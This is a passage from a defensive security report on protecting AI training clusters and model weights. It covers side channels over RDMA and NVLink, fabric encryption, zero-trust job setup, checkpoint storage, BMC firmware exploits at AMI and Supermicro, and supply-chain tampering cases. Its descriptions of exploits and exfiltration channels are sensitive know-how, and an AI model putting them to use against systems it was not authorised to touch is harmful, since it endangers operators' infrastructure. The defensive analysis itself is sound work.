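Recent work concentrates on clouds, where unrelated customers share hardware. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how one customer can slow down everyone else on a shared network card by exhausting its small memories and processing units. *MTRDMA* (2026) measured a similar attack that reduced the victim's performance by 94.5 percent. A quota on the connections and memory regions each customer could create cut the loss to 0.08 percent. The quota applies only when a program sets up these resources, so it adds no work to data transfers.

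Attackers can also learn from traffic they can't read. *Pythia* (2019) timed a network card's responses to work out whether someone else had recently used a piece of data. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with the NVLink connections between GPUs. On two older GPU generations, the P100 and V100, it measured delays caused by other users' traffic and read NVIDIA's performance-tuning counters. This identified which of 18 applications was running, with scores of up to 97.8 percent on a measure that penalizes both misses and false matches.

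They also used NVLink as a covert channel between two GPUs and reached about 70 kilobits per second. At that rate, it would take about four milliseconds to send a 256-bit key and about seven years to send the 2 TB reference model. The channel ends at another GPU in the same machine, so a thief would still need a way to get the data out of the building.

Zhang and colleagues also found leakage between virtual machines (software that divides one server into several). They could identify which of 50 cartoon characters a neighboring virtual machine was rendering, with a score of about 88 percent. But they had rented a whole four-GPU machine from Google and divided it themselves, so the experiment proves that linked GPUs leak, not that Google puts different customers on linked GPUs. NVIDIA offers a driver setting that restricts access to the counters, but a cloud customer who can install an older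 driver can avoid it. When attacker and victim shared a virtual machine, timing alone gave a score above 83 percent. The researchers left newer generations of NVLink for future work.

### From the laboratory to a production cluster

These experiments don't show how often such attacks would succeed on real clusters. The researchers chose the equipment, knew how it was configured and gave their attacker access that a real intruder would first have to gain. In a cluster used by a single developer, the local user would have to be a malicious employee, an outsider with a stolen account or compromised software. The storage attacks targeted disks and server memory, and nobody in these studies stole a model from a GPU. The attacks are still relevant to GPU memory because GPUDirect relies on the same kind of connections and keys.

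A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because remote reads leave little trace. After these experiments, an operator can no longer assume that a packet comes from the machine named in it, or that file permissions protect a disk on the network.

### Separating machines and moving the controls

InfiniBand can divide a network into partitions. Every packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and a network card discards packets whose key isn't on its list. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. Limited members can't exchange packets with each other. An operator could make the storage servers full members and the computing servers limited members, so that every job can reach storage but can't use that partition to reach another job. Ethernet clusters use virtual networks for the same purpose.

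Switches should also enforce these rules, because an intruder may control the connected server. In the 2022 experiments, an administrator could change an InfiniBand card's network address for several seconds before the central software restored it, long enough to start forging packets. Management traffic needs separate switches or very strict filtering, because an attacker who reaches a server's BMC can work beneath all of these controls.

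Partitions don't separate two users on one machine. The simplest remedy is to give each customer, or each sensitive job, whole servers. Where that costs too much, the operator can split one card into several virtual cards, one per customer. This separates the customers' connections, but the customers still compete for the card's internal resources, so quotas remain useful.

The operator can also move enforcement to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) proposes running the storage connection on such a card and issuing memory keys that expire quickly and cover only a small region. An intruder with full control of the server could still misuse the server's legitimate access, but couldn't change the rules or use another machine's address. This works only if the server can't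 administer the card, and the operator must also secure the DPU itself.

Switches can do some of the checking too. Xing, Hsu and colleagues built Bedrock, which uses programmable switches to authenticate senders, control access and keep logs. They report that data transfers still ran at normal RDMA speed. According to Taranov and colleagues, Bedrock can't stop forged congestion notices, which look exactly like real ones.

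### Encryption in the fabric

Encryption between network cards deals with forged senders more directly. In 2020, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed sRDMA, in which the cards encrypt and authenticate RDMA traffic. The usual packet counter has only 24 bits, so a card sending 200 million messages per second uses up every value in about 80 milliseconds (Taranov, 2020). An attacker could then resend an old packet when its number comes up again. To prevent this, sRDMA keeps a 64-bit counter at both ends, which would last about 2,900 years at that speed.

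Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI and scientific networks, includes similar protection. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 and lists sRDMA and ReDMArk, both of which Hoefler also worked on, among its inspirations. The standard groups network cards into secure domains. A management service gives every card in a domain the same secret key, so cards outside the domain can't read its traffic or forge packets that its members will accept.

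Keys must be replaced often at these speeds. One key may encrypt between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on the assumptions about attackers. A card sending 4,096-byte packets at 400 gigabits per second sends about 12 million per second, so it would reach the limit for its own key in between 11 seconds and 33 minutes. If 576 cards used one key directly, they would reach even the higher limit in less than four seconds. The standard therefore lets each card derive its own key from the domain key and replace it automatically as the packet count rises.

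Encryption adds an 8-byte counter and a 16-byte authentication tag to each packet, about 0.6 percent of a 4,096-byte packet before any other security fields. Any added delay depends on the card, so an operator should measure a real training job with encryption on and off before buying thousands of cards.

Encryption is optional in the standard, and it ends at the network card. Protecting the path from there to the accelerator requires a separate mechanism. Switches must be able to mark packets as delayed, so those marks are left unauthenticated, and a compromised switch could still slow traffic. Because all members share the domain key, an attacker who extracts it from one card can read or forge traffic throughout the domain. Giving each job its own domain limits the damage.

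### Zero trust for one training job

Guo and Tomlinson use the term zero trust for their advice to verify every request, even from inside the network. An illustrative training job on 2,304 servers, enough for the 9,216 GPUs in NVIDIA's plan, might go through these steps:

1. A researcher signs in with a hardware security key and submits a signed training program. The scheduler verifies the signature and checks that she may use this dataset and this many machines.
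2. Each server the scheduler selects sends attestation of its firmware and software. If it passes, it receives a certificate, a signed statement that it belongs to this job for the next hour.
3. The network's key service checks the certificates and sends the job's encryption key to those servers' network cards. The switches place the same machines in one partition.
4. The servers show their certificates to the storage system, which lets them read the chosen dataset and write this job's checkpoints.
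5. Every hour, each server sends new attestation to renew its certificate. A replacement for a broken machine starts at step 2.
6. When the job ends, the key service destroys the encryption key, and the servers clear their accelerators' memory before accepting other work.

An intruder who steals a server's certificate and private key can impersonate it for at most an hour and can reach only this job's data. The checks happen when machines join or renew their certificates, so they don't delay individual packets, but they add a new way for training to fail. Hourly renewal on 2,304 servers means about 55,000 renewals per day. If one in 100,000 failed and stopped the job, training would halt roughly every two days, so the system needs retries and a short grace period.

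Zero trust protects the largest training runs least. It confines an intruder to one job, but a frontier run may fill the whole cluster, and its machines must be able to write to each other's memory. The operator then depends more on keeping intruders off every server and protecting what the job saves to storage.

### Checkpoint storage

A checkpoint of the reference model is much larger than its weights. Training with Adam, a common optimizer, often keeps 14 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the working weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 each for two running averages that guide later updates. One trillion parameters therefore take 14 TB, but a thief needs only the 2 TB of working weights to run the model.

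If the job saves a checkpoint every half hour, a 100-day run produces 4,800 of them, or 67 petabytes. Many machines need access to them, because every server reads its share after a restart and other jobs test the model's progress. Guo and Tomlinson describe a recovery method in which the surviving machines recompute only the work lost in a failure, so servers would read checkpoints less often.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. In practice, each program should get only the rights it needs:

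| Who | Needs to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Write new checkpoints, read the latest | Change or delete old ones |
| Test job | Read the working weights | Read the other 12 TB, write anything |
| Cleanup program | Delete expired checkpoints | Read them |
| Storage administrators | Maintain the disks | Obtain decryption keys |

Access rights aren't enough to protect a checkpoint if someone can forge storage commands, as the 2022 experiments showed. The training job should also hash each piece it saves and sign the full list of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the piece changes. Before a restart, each server should check its piece against the signed list. A 14 TB checkpoint split across 2,304 servers is about 6 GB per server, which takes three seconds to hash at 2 GB per second.

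An attacker could still replace the newest checkpoint with an older one that has a valid signature, and the job would lose days of work. To prevent this, the signed list should include the training step, and the scheduler should keep its own record of the latest step. Hashes also can't detect errors that entered the model before it was saved, whether from a faulty chip or an attacker inside the job.

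Old checkpoints are a risk because those from late in a run may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Deleting the files may leave copies in backups, so the operator should encrypt each checkpoint with its own key and destroy that key too. The operator should not delete every old checkpoint, though, because if someone tampers with a run in its third week and engineers notice in the eighth, they need a copy from before the tampering. The operator could keep the ten most recent checkpoints and one from each day, a total of 110 for the whole run, and require two people to approve releasing the key to any daily copy.

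## Laboratory attacks on server firmware

Partitions, certificates and attestation protect a cluster only if the firmware that starts each server is sound. Researchers have repeatedly taken control of that firmware in laboratories, mostly through the BMC.

### How a GPU server starts

The details differ between designs, but a well-protected server starts roughly in this order:

| Order | What starts | What it does | What should check it |
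|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root of trust | Checks other firmware before it runs | Nothing, since its first code is fixed in the chip |
| 2 | BMC | Runs its own small operating system and answers administrators | Root of trust |
| 3 | Boot firmware, usually of a type called UEFI | Prepares the processor and memory, then loads the operating system | Root of trust or the main processor |
| 4 | Operating system | Runs drivers and the training software | Boot firmware, if a feature called Secure Boot is on |
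| 5 | Accelerator and network-card firmware | Runs the devices | A root of trust in each device |

Some device firmware starts earlier, when the main power comes on, and the operating system's drivers load the rest.

The BMC needs only standby power, so it is running and reachable before the main processor starts. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk by the founder of the security company runZero, reports that on Dell servers the BMC also supplies virtual disks whose code the main processor runs before any operating system loads. Whoever controls the BMC can therefore influence almost everything that starts after the BMC does.

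An intruder who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can keep that control after the operating system is reinstalled, because the BMC stores its firmware, settings and accounts on a separate memory chip. Updating the firmware may not remove the intruder either, since the BMC usually installs the update and reports the new version itself. Malware called iLOBleed, which researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked firmware updates and stayed in place.

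To be sure the firmware is clean, an operator has to rewrite the chip with an external programmer or replace the board. At 30 minutes per server, ten technicians would need almost three working weeks to get through the 2,304 servers in the earlier training example.

### NVIDIA's attack on a common controller

NVIDIA's attack team studied BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use, and presented the work in *Breaking BMC* (2023), a talk at the security conference DEF CON. A later account, NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, reports that the team found 18 flaws and developed nine working exploits without the source code.

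One exploit let anyone who could reach the login service run their own code on the BMC without a password. The attack was fairly easy because the firmware lacked protections that ordinary computers have had for years, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. Other exploits required a login, but small differences in response time revealed valid usernames, and a flaw known since 2013 then let the team guess passwords offline.

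The team used the BMC to get into the server's operating system without an account on it. They also changed the boot firmware's settings and turned off Secure Boot. An intruder with this much control could read model weights from an ordinary server's main memory, though the team didn't try to steal a model.

AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated updates with its customers, while NVIDIA published its own notices so that its customers could act sooner. NVIDIA doesn't report how many vendors were affected or how many servers received the updates.

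### A flaw that attackers used

The security company Eclypsium later found another way past the login in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085. In some cases the firmware did not require a password for requests from the server it was installed in, and an outsider could forge such a request. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that an attacker needed only to reach the BMC's management interface, over the network or from the server.

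The attacker could then create an administrator account, install malware, alter firmware or possibly damage components with excess voltage. They could also try to make every BMC on the same network segment restart endlessly, which might be worse for a training run than password theft.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on an Asus server and on the HPE Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs. It found the same flaw in an ASRock Rack device by reading the code, and estimated that more than a dozen of AMI's manufacturer customers were affected. About 1,000 potentially vulnerable interfaces were reachable from the internet. The flaw resembled one that AMI had patched in 2023, but Eclypsium couldn't tell whether the old fix was incomplete or a later change had introduced the flaw.

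AMI sent fixes to the manufacturers, which had to build them into their own updates, and operators then had to take servers offline to install them. Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published its findings, but on June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-54085* lists July 16 as the deadline for action, which binds US federal agencies.

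It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's podcast episode *BTS #54*, but Moore dates earlier attacks through HPE's controllers to 2017 and 2018. The listing is good evidence that attacks on BMCs happen outside laboratories, but it names no victims, so it doesn't show whether an AI cluster was among them.

### Supermicro's three repairs

NVIDIA's team also found a flaw in how Supermicro's BMCs checked firmware updates. Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025, but the security company Binarly got around it and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (Ivanov, 2025, *Broken Trust*).

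An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could install altered firmware that passed the signature check and gave them lasting control of both the BMC and the main operating system. The check relied on a table inside each update file that listed which parts the signature covered. An attacker could supply a false table that directed the check to genuine code elsewhere in the file, and put the altered code where the BMC would run it.

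One of the boards had a root of trust, but it checked only the first program the BMC loaded. Binarly altered a later part of the BMC's operating system, and the board ran the altered code. The board also let an administrator install an older firmware version.

Supermicro fixed these flaws too, and Binarly bypassed both fixes. One update had removed checks that an earlier update added. Ivanov (2026) concludes in *Have you patched?* that the third set of fixes, released in January 2026 after more than a year of repairs, blocks this kind of attack. The new version also rejects older firmware, but only because the file layout has changed, and Supermicro kept its old signing keys. One of the new checks runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control might bypass it.

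Binarly benefits from publicity because it sells tools that detect such flaws, but Supermicro confirmed the findings. The two flaws from September 2025 received severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025), compared with 10 for the AMI flaw. The lower scores make sense for each flaw alone, because an attacker must already have administrator access. Operators should still patch both quickly, since a stolen password or login bypass could supply that access, and the altered firmware would remain after a password change. In September 2025, CISA's assessment in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) listed no known exploitation of one of them.

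### What 2026 has added

For his August 2026 talk, Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. He used AI models to search the code, then tested promising leads on emulated and real hardware. The work used 38 billion tokens in one month. He found 123 confirmed flaws in BMCs and other remote-management equipment from 31 vendors and rated 23 of them high or critical.

Attackers need a login to exploit most of the flaws, but Moore also found four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, that give an attacker administrator rights without one. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected implementations, including those of Dell, HPE, Supermicro and AMI. runZero had drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors and was withholding technical details while the vendors prepared fixes. Attackers can run similar searches with AI models, so vendors may have less time than usual to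 fix flaws.

Moore also scanned 130,448 management devices inside corporate networks. Using flaws known before his research, an attacker on the network could have taken over 8.3 percent of them without a password. Adding his findings raises the share to 29.2 percent. The sample includes a lot of old equipment, so the figure for a new AI cluster could be much lower.

Passwords are also a weak point. IPMI, an older protocol for controlling BMCs, requires the BMC to send a value computed from the account's password before the user has logged in. An attacker can test guesses against this value on their own computer. Some HPE controllers shipped with eight-digit passwords, which have 100 million possible values, and Moore estimates that one GPU could try them all in seconds. At 10 billion guesses per second, trying every 16-character password of letters and digits would take more than 100 billion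 years. A patch can't remove this weakness without violating the IPMI standard, so operators need long, random passwords or a different protocol.

In May 2026, according to btw.media, researchers at Lava recovered the factory-format passwords of two modern Supermicro systems that an unnamed GPU provider had left reachable from the internet. They didn't log in, and they say the provider later fixed the exposure.

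### Isolating the controllers

The first defense is to keep attackers from reaching the BMC. A separate management network would have stopped anyone outside it from exploiting the AMI flaw remotely, but such networks commonly have three gaps.

Some BMCs share the server's ordinary network port. On several makes, an administrator can switch the BMC to this port with a single command, which puts it back on the network the operator wanted to isolate it from. A dedicated port and regular checks of this setting reduce the risk.

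An intruder can also reach the BMC from the server it manages. In OpenBMC, open-source firmware that several manufacturers build on, anyone with full control of the server's operating system gets administrator rights on the BMC through an internal channel that requires no password. This matters most to companies that rent out whole servers. Moore recommends disabling the channel.

A compromised BMC can attack others on the same network. To prevent this, Moore suggests giving each device its own virtual network. Standard Ethernet allows only 4,094 virtual networks, so the operator of a very large cluster may have to configure its switches to block traffic between BMCs instead.

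Network rules also don't cover the bus inside the server that the BMC uses to query GPUs, network cards and power supplies for information about themselves. Moore found that BMCs accept the responses without authentication and that errors in processing them can corrupt the BMC's memory. A malicious component could therefore attack the BMC from inside the server. Moving network controls onto a DPU adds another device to secure, and TechSpot lists NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC among those with login flaws.

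### Signed boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot and measured boot deal with altered firmware in different ways. With secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to start it if the check fails. With measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next before starting it. A security chip combines the hashes in a register:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, and ‖ means concatenation. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If someone alters the BMC's firmware, the final value changes, and no software that starts later can restore the original. The root of trust has to make the first measurement, because a compromised BMC could report a false firmware version, as happened with iLOBleed.

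During attestation, the machine reports this final value, and the key service releases keys only if the value is on its approved list. Guo and Tomlinson consider a hardware root of trust effective against attacks on boot firmware, but the Supermicro board shows that its effectiveness depends on how much of the startup process it checks.

Attestation can also miss attacks that happen after startup. NVIDIA's attack through the login service took over a BMC that was already running, so the recorded hashes would not have changed. Even hourly attestation would keep returning the same good values unless something measured the running firmware again.

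Firmware with a valid signature can still have flaws, because the signature only proves who approved it. Eclypsium found the AMI flaw in HPE's latest official firmware, so even a perfect signature check would have accepted that firmware. Old versions are a particular problem, because their signatures remain valid after researchers publish their flaws.

Downgrade protection addresses this with a minimum version number that the chip stores permanently. When the vendor fixes a serious flaw, it raises the minimum, and the chip then rejects anything older. The operator can't go back if the new version turns out to be unstable, so it will want to try an update on some servers before raising the minimum. If the 2,304 servers receive the update at a rate of 100 per day, the approved list has to include both versions for more than three weeks, and an attacker can exploit the old one during that time.

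### Open firmware and outside review

Secrecy has not protected BMC firmware well. NVIDIA's team and Moore both worked from compiled firmware files, and Eclypsium used leaked AMI source code in its 2023 research. Secrecy also makes it hard for customers to check the firmware before they buy it.

Anyone can check open firmware for flaws, but someone has to do the work. Google researchers found a login bypass in OpenBMC in 2021, and Moore found more flaws in its login process in 2026. Open firmware also needs ordinary maintenance. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-8058* describes a 2026 fix for a version of OpenBMC that could write a user's password into a log.

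Caliptra, a project started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, publishes the circuit design and firmware of a small root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors and accelerators. This root of trust can measure a chip's firmware from the first step of startup and sign the result. Outsiders can study the design, but they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. Caliptra also doesn't remove flaws from the firmware it measures.

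OCP SAFE, a program of the Open Compute Project (an industry group that shares hardware designs), covers server firmware. Approved security companies review a vendor's code and publish a short signed report that lists unresolved flaws and the hash of the version they examined. An operator can compare this hash with the one in a server's attestation to confirm that the server runs the reviewed version.

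The vendor pays for the review, and even a careful reviewer can miss a flaw. Each report also covers only one version. An emergency patch contains unreviewed code and has a new hash, and CISA's deadline for fixing the AMI flaw was only three weeks. An operator should install such a patch without waiting for a full review, and ask the vendor to have the changes reviewed afterwards.

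## Cases of tampered and discarded hardware

The firmware flaws that Eclypsium, Binarly and Moore found were mistakes. Someone who handles a server before it reaches its owner can also alter it on purpose, by changing the firmware or adding a chip. One such program, run by the United States, is well documented. The evidence for most other cases is much weaker.

### Interception in transit

NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article by the head of the agency's Access and Target Development unit, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repacked the equipment and sent it on to the buyer. A beacon contacts whoever planted it and gives them access to the device. One beacon connected back to the NSA after several months, and the agency used the connection to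 break further into the device and survey the network around it. The unit's head counts these operations among the most productive of the agency's hacking division.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in May 2014, with photographs of the work. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identified the equipment in one photograph as a Cisco router. Cisco noted in its *Customer Recommendations* that the text names no specific Cisco products and describes no implant techniques. The article is strong evidence that the NSA intercepted and bugged equipment, but it doesn't show how often, or whether the implants were chips or altered firmware.

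Schneier (2015) reports in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama and that the company began shipping some equipment to fake addresses. This can work because an interceptor has to know which box is going to the target. It would work less well for an AI developer, whose shipments would be easier to recognize because few other customers order racks by the thousand.

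### The Supermicro reports

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had tiny chips placed on motherboards made for Supermicro, a California server company. According to a summary by the trade outlet DCD, the report claimed that Amazon found the chips while considering buying Elemental Technologies and told the FBI, and that Apple found one too. Apple and Amazon denied this and called for a retraction. The US Department of Homeland Security disputed the report, and the NSA said it was "befuddled".

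Supermicro hired an outside firm, Nardello & Co., to test its motherboards, and the firm found no malicious chips (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*). Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had tested a "representative sample", including the type of board shown in the article, but didn't say how many boards were in the sample. If 300 randomly chosen boards are all clean, one can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all boards are altered. That would be strong evidence against mass tampering, but the test could easily miss a few dozen altered boards meant for selected customers.

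Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, found the attack plausible but didn't believe Bloomberg's report. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on many motherboards, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. He also said there were easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. The firmware attacks support this second point, because altered firmware adds no part for an inspector to find.

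A second Bloomberg report that October, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Hacked Supermicro hardware is found in a U.S. telecom company's server* (2018), named its source. Yossi Appleboum, whose company scans data centers for suspicious hardware, said unusual communications had led his team to a server with an implant in its Ethernet connector. He gave Bloomberg documents and analysis, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the client, so outsiders couldn't check the finding. Supermicro said it knew of no such device.

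The same reporters returned to the subject in 2021. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, described three incidents:

- In 2010, the US Defense Department found thousands of servers sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that handle startup.
- In 2014, Intel discovered that Chinese hackers had entered its network through one server, which had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
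- In 2015, the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip containing backdoor code.

Only the last of these needs an added chip. Supermicro (2021) gave some support to the account of the Intel incident, acknowledging that an Intel employee had once raised a question. The company said that it couldn't verify the problem but took steps anyway, and that it had since replaced the update site with a more secure one. It rejected the article as a whole. The NSA said it could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg described to it had occurred.

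Eight years after the first report, nobody has let outsiders examine one of the alleged added chips, and the claim that they exist remains unproven. The update-site claim is easier to believe because that attack would not have required access to a factory.

### Undocumented radios in power equipment

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid. The experts had also reportedly found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The article relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices were found. A cellular radio could let someone reach the equipment without passing through its owner's firewall. The same concern applies to power equipment on an AI campus.

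The US Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), two communicated in ways that didn't match their documentation, and the department judged both cases unintentional and harmless. It noted that manufacturers often document only the communication features they have activated. Reuters added that some energy companies had received the analysis but the public had not.

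This makes the original report less alarming without refuting it. Even if 30 randomly chosen inverters included no malicious device, almost 10 percent of all the inverters could still be malicious, and the result doesn't cover the batteries. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) nonetheless barred most new foreign-made inverter models that allow remote communication. Mondaq's *FCC Issues Updates To Covered List Entry On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) reports that the FCC extended the rule to wired connections in August.

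### AI servers

The best-known recent cases involving AI servers concern smuggling. None involves a malicious implant, but they show defenders how easily people can open, relabel or divert this equipment on its way to a customer.

In August 2025, Reuters reported in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers from Dell and Supermicro to catch buyers who illegally sent them on to China. According to the report, five people in the server supply chain knew about the trackers but not who had installed them or where along the route. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, adds that some trackers were inside the servers, though most were apparently in the packaging. The government hadn't confirmed the practice when The Decoder published *U.S. authorities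 have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*. An attacker would need the same kind of access to the shipments to install a backdoor.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with diverting NVIDIA-based servers to China, in a scheme said to involve about $2.5 billion in sales. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes camera images of workers using hair dryers to loosen serial-number labels and move them to empty dummy servers, which would satisfy inspectors. Supermicro was not a defendant and said the alleged conduct violated its policies.

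In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace an NVIDIA GB300 rack in a Shanghai data center to a customer in Malaysia. According to News Bricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), the numbers came from Chinese filings, because a local firm had pledged the rack as security for a bank loan. Gigabyte said that the buyer's contract prohibited resale and that it didn't know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

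A printed number can help trace equipment whose holder isn't hiding it, but it can't prove that a box contains the right machine. An identity key inside the accelerator is much better evidence because nobody can peel it off, but the key doesn't reveal whether someone has soldered an extra chip next to the accelerator.

### Building an implant and finding one

In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins added a malicious chip to a Cisco firewall using about $200 worth of tools and parts. He soldered the chip, which was about 5 millimeters square, to the board where it could reach the firewall's serial port. When the firewall started, the chip impersonated an administrator at that port, triggered password recovery and created a new administrator account.

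In 2018, Trammell Hudson tested an attack closer to the one in the Bloomberg story. He attached hardware to the line between the BMC on a Supermicro board and its flash memory, and changed the firmware as the BMC read it. The stored copy stayed the same, so an inspector who removed the flash chip and read it would have found no change. A root of trust could catch the altered code as it loads, unless the implant delivers the original code during the check and altered code afterwards.

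These experiments prove that the attack is feasible and cheap for someone with the equipment on their bench, but they don't support the claim that anyone did it to Supermicro's customers.

An attacker with access to a chip factory could change the circuit inside a chip, which no photograph of the board would show. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well microscope images can reveal such changes on four chips, whose smallest features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometers. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, so they no longer matched the finished chips. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the files. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three it missed were on the 28-nanometer chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells,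 the building blocks of a digital circuit.

That is a good result for the chips tested, but AI accelerators are far larger and have finer features. On a chip with one billion cells, the same false-alarm rate of about one in 3,000 would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. The method also needs the original design files, which chip companies guard closely, and it destroys the chip. A buyer could at best persuade the manufacturer to examine a few samples, which would provide little evidence about a chip altered for one customer.

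### Inspecting racks by the thousand

In NVIDIA's design, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs arrives as about 1,400 racks with 25,000 trays. If an inspector needs 20 minutes to open a tray, photograph it and have software compare the photo with a trusted reference, inspecting all the trays would take about four person-years, which is affordable for a facility of this value. X-raying every board at two hours per tray would take 25 person-years and probably delay the facility's opening.

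Inspectors would spend much of their time on harmless differences. Manufacturers replace one supplier's capacitor with another's, or leave out a part that a customer didn't order. If trays differed from their documents as often as the Energy Department's inverters did, two in 30, the inspectors would have almost 1,700 trays to explain. They could reduce that number by asking the manufacturer for a list of approved substitutions, though an attacker inside the company could add an entry to the list.

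Random sampling is useful only against widespread tampering. A sample of 300 trays would probably expose tampering that affects 1 percent of the cluster, but if an attacker altered only one tray in the building, the sample would have a 1.2 percent chance of including it. The NSA's newsletter describes targeted tampering, and an attacker may need to alter only one server in the right place.

A sensible plan would have the operator check every tray's shipping seals, photograph its boards, and require attestation from every device that supports it. X-ray inspection costs more, so the operator would limit it to a random sample and the trays that will handle keys or sit at a network boundary, where an implant would be most useful to an attacker.

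An air gap or a deny-by-default rule can stop an implant that has passed inspection from contacting its operator over the ordinary network. An unexplained attempt to connect is also one of the better signs that a machine is compromised. Neither measure stops an implant that has its own radio or is designed only to damage a training run.

### What buyers ask of suppliers

For hardware, the SL5 draft follows a NIST guide, SP 800-161 Revision 1, which adapts the SP 800-53 control catalog to supply chains. The guide recommends that organizations assess suppliers before buying, check that components are authentic, inspect them at random or when there is reason for suspicion, and control how they are repaired and discarded.

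According to the draft's *Security Architecture Overview*, an operator should rank its components by how critical they are, buy from lists of qualified manufacturers and reassess suppliers continuously. Suppliers must pass the requirements on to their subcontractors. This matters because Bloomberg's 2018 report and Appleboum both blamed subcontractors, not Supermicro. The draft also calls for a diverse supply base "where feasible". This is often not feasible for frontier accelerators, because few companies make them and software written for one doesn't run unchanged on another.

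WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for data center developers, turns similar ideas into contract terms. Suppliers should disclose their ownership and the origin of their equipment, list its components, authenticate updates, and report flaws and incidents. The buyer should keep the right to audit, test, replace parts and end the contract. Large buyers can insist on these terms more easily than small ones, but even they may struggle when accelerators are scarce. Guo and Tomlinson describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, and partly blame intense demand.

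Supermicro's 2018 letter is an example of the assurances a supplier can offer. The company said that it tested every layer of every board, kept its own employees at its contractors' factories and gave no single employee, team or contractor unrestricted access to a complete design. A supplier's checks against the design can catch a part that a factory worker adds, but not one that someone put into the design itself or added after the equipment shipped.

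### Failed parts and visiting technicians

Hardware keeps entering and leaving a cluster once it is running. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, nearly eight per day. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory another 72. Later that year, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues studied two other Meta clusters and found failure rates that would mean about five and 13 interruptions per day, respectively, on 16,384 GPUs.

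At the interruption rate in Meta's Llama report, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 47 interruptions per day, about 25 of them caused by GPUs or their memory. Many faults disappear after a restart, so fewer parts than that need replacing. But if technicians pulled only ten trays per day and sent them back with their drives still installed, 40 drives would leave the building each day.

| Part | Keeps data without power? | What it may hold |
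|---|---|---|
| Solid-state and hard drives | Yes | Checkpoints, training data, logs |
| Flash memory of the BMC and boot firmware | Yes | Passwords, network settings, certificates, altered firmware |
| Network cards and DPUs | Yes, in their flash memory or storage | Firmware, settings, sometimes keys |
| Switches | Yes | Network maps, passwords, keys |
| Accelerator memory | Normally no | Weights and users' data while running |
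| Server's main memory | Normally no | The same, unless the hardware encrypts it |

Some servers have special memory modules that keep their contents when the power is off, and even ordinary memory fades gradually. In 2008, researchers at Princeton cooled memory chips to about −50°C and found that fewer than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. High-bandwidth memory is harder to attack this way because it sits in the same package as the accelerator, but waiting several minutes before a part leaves the room is an easy precaution.

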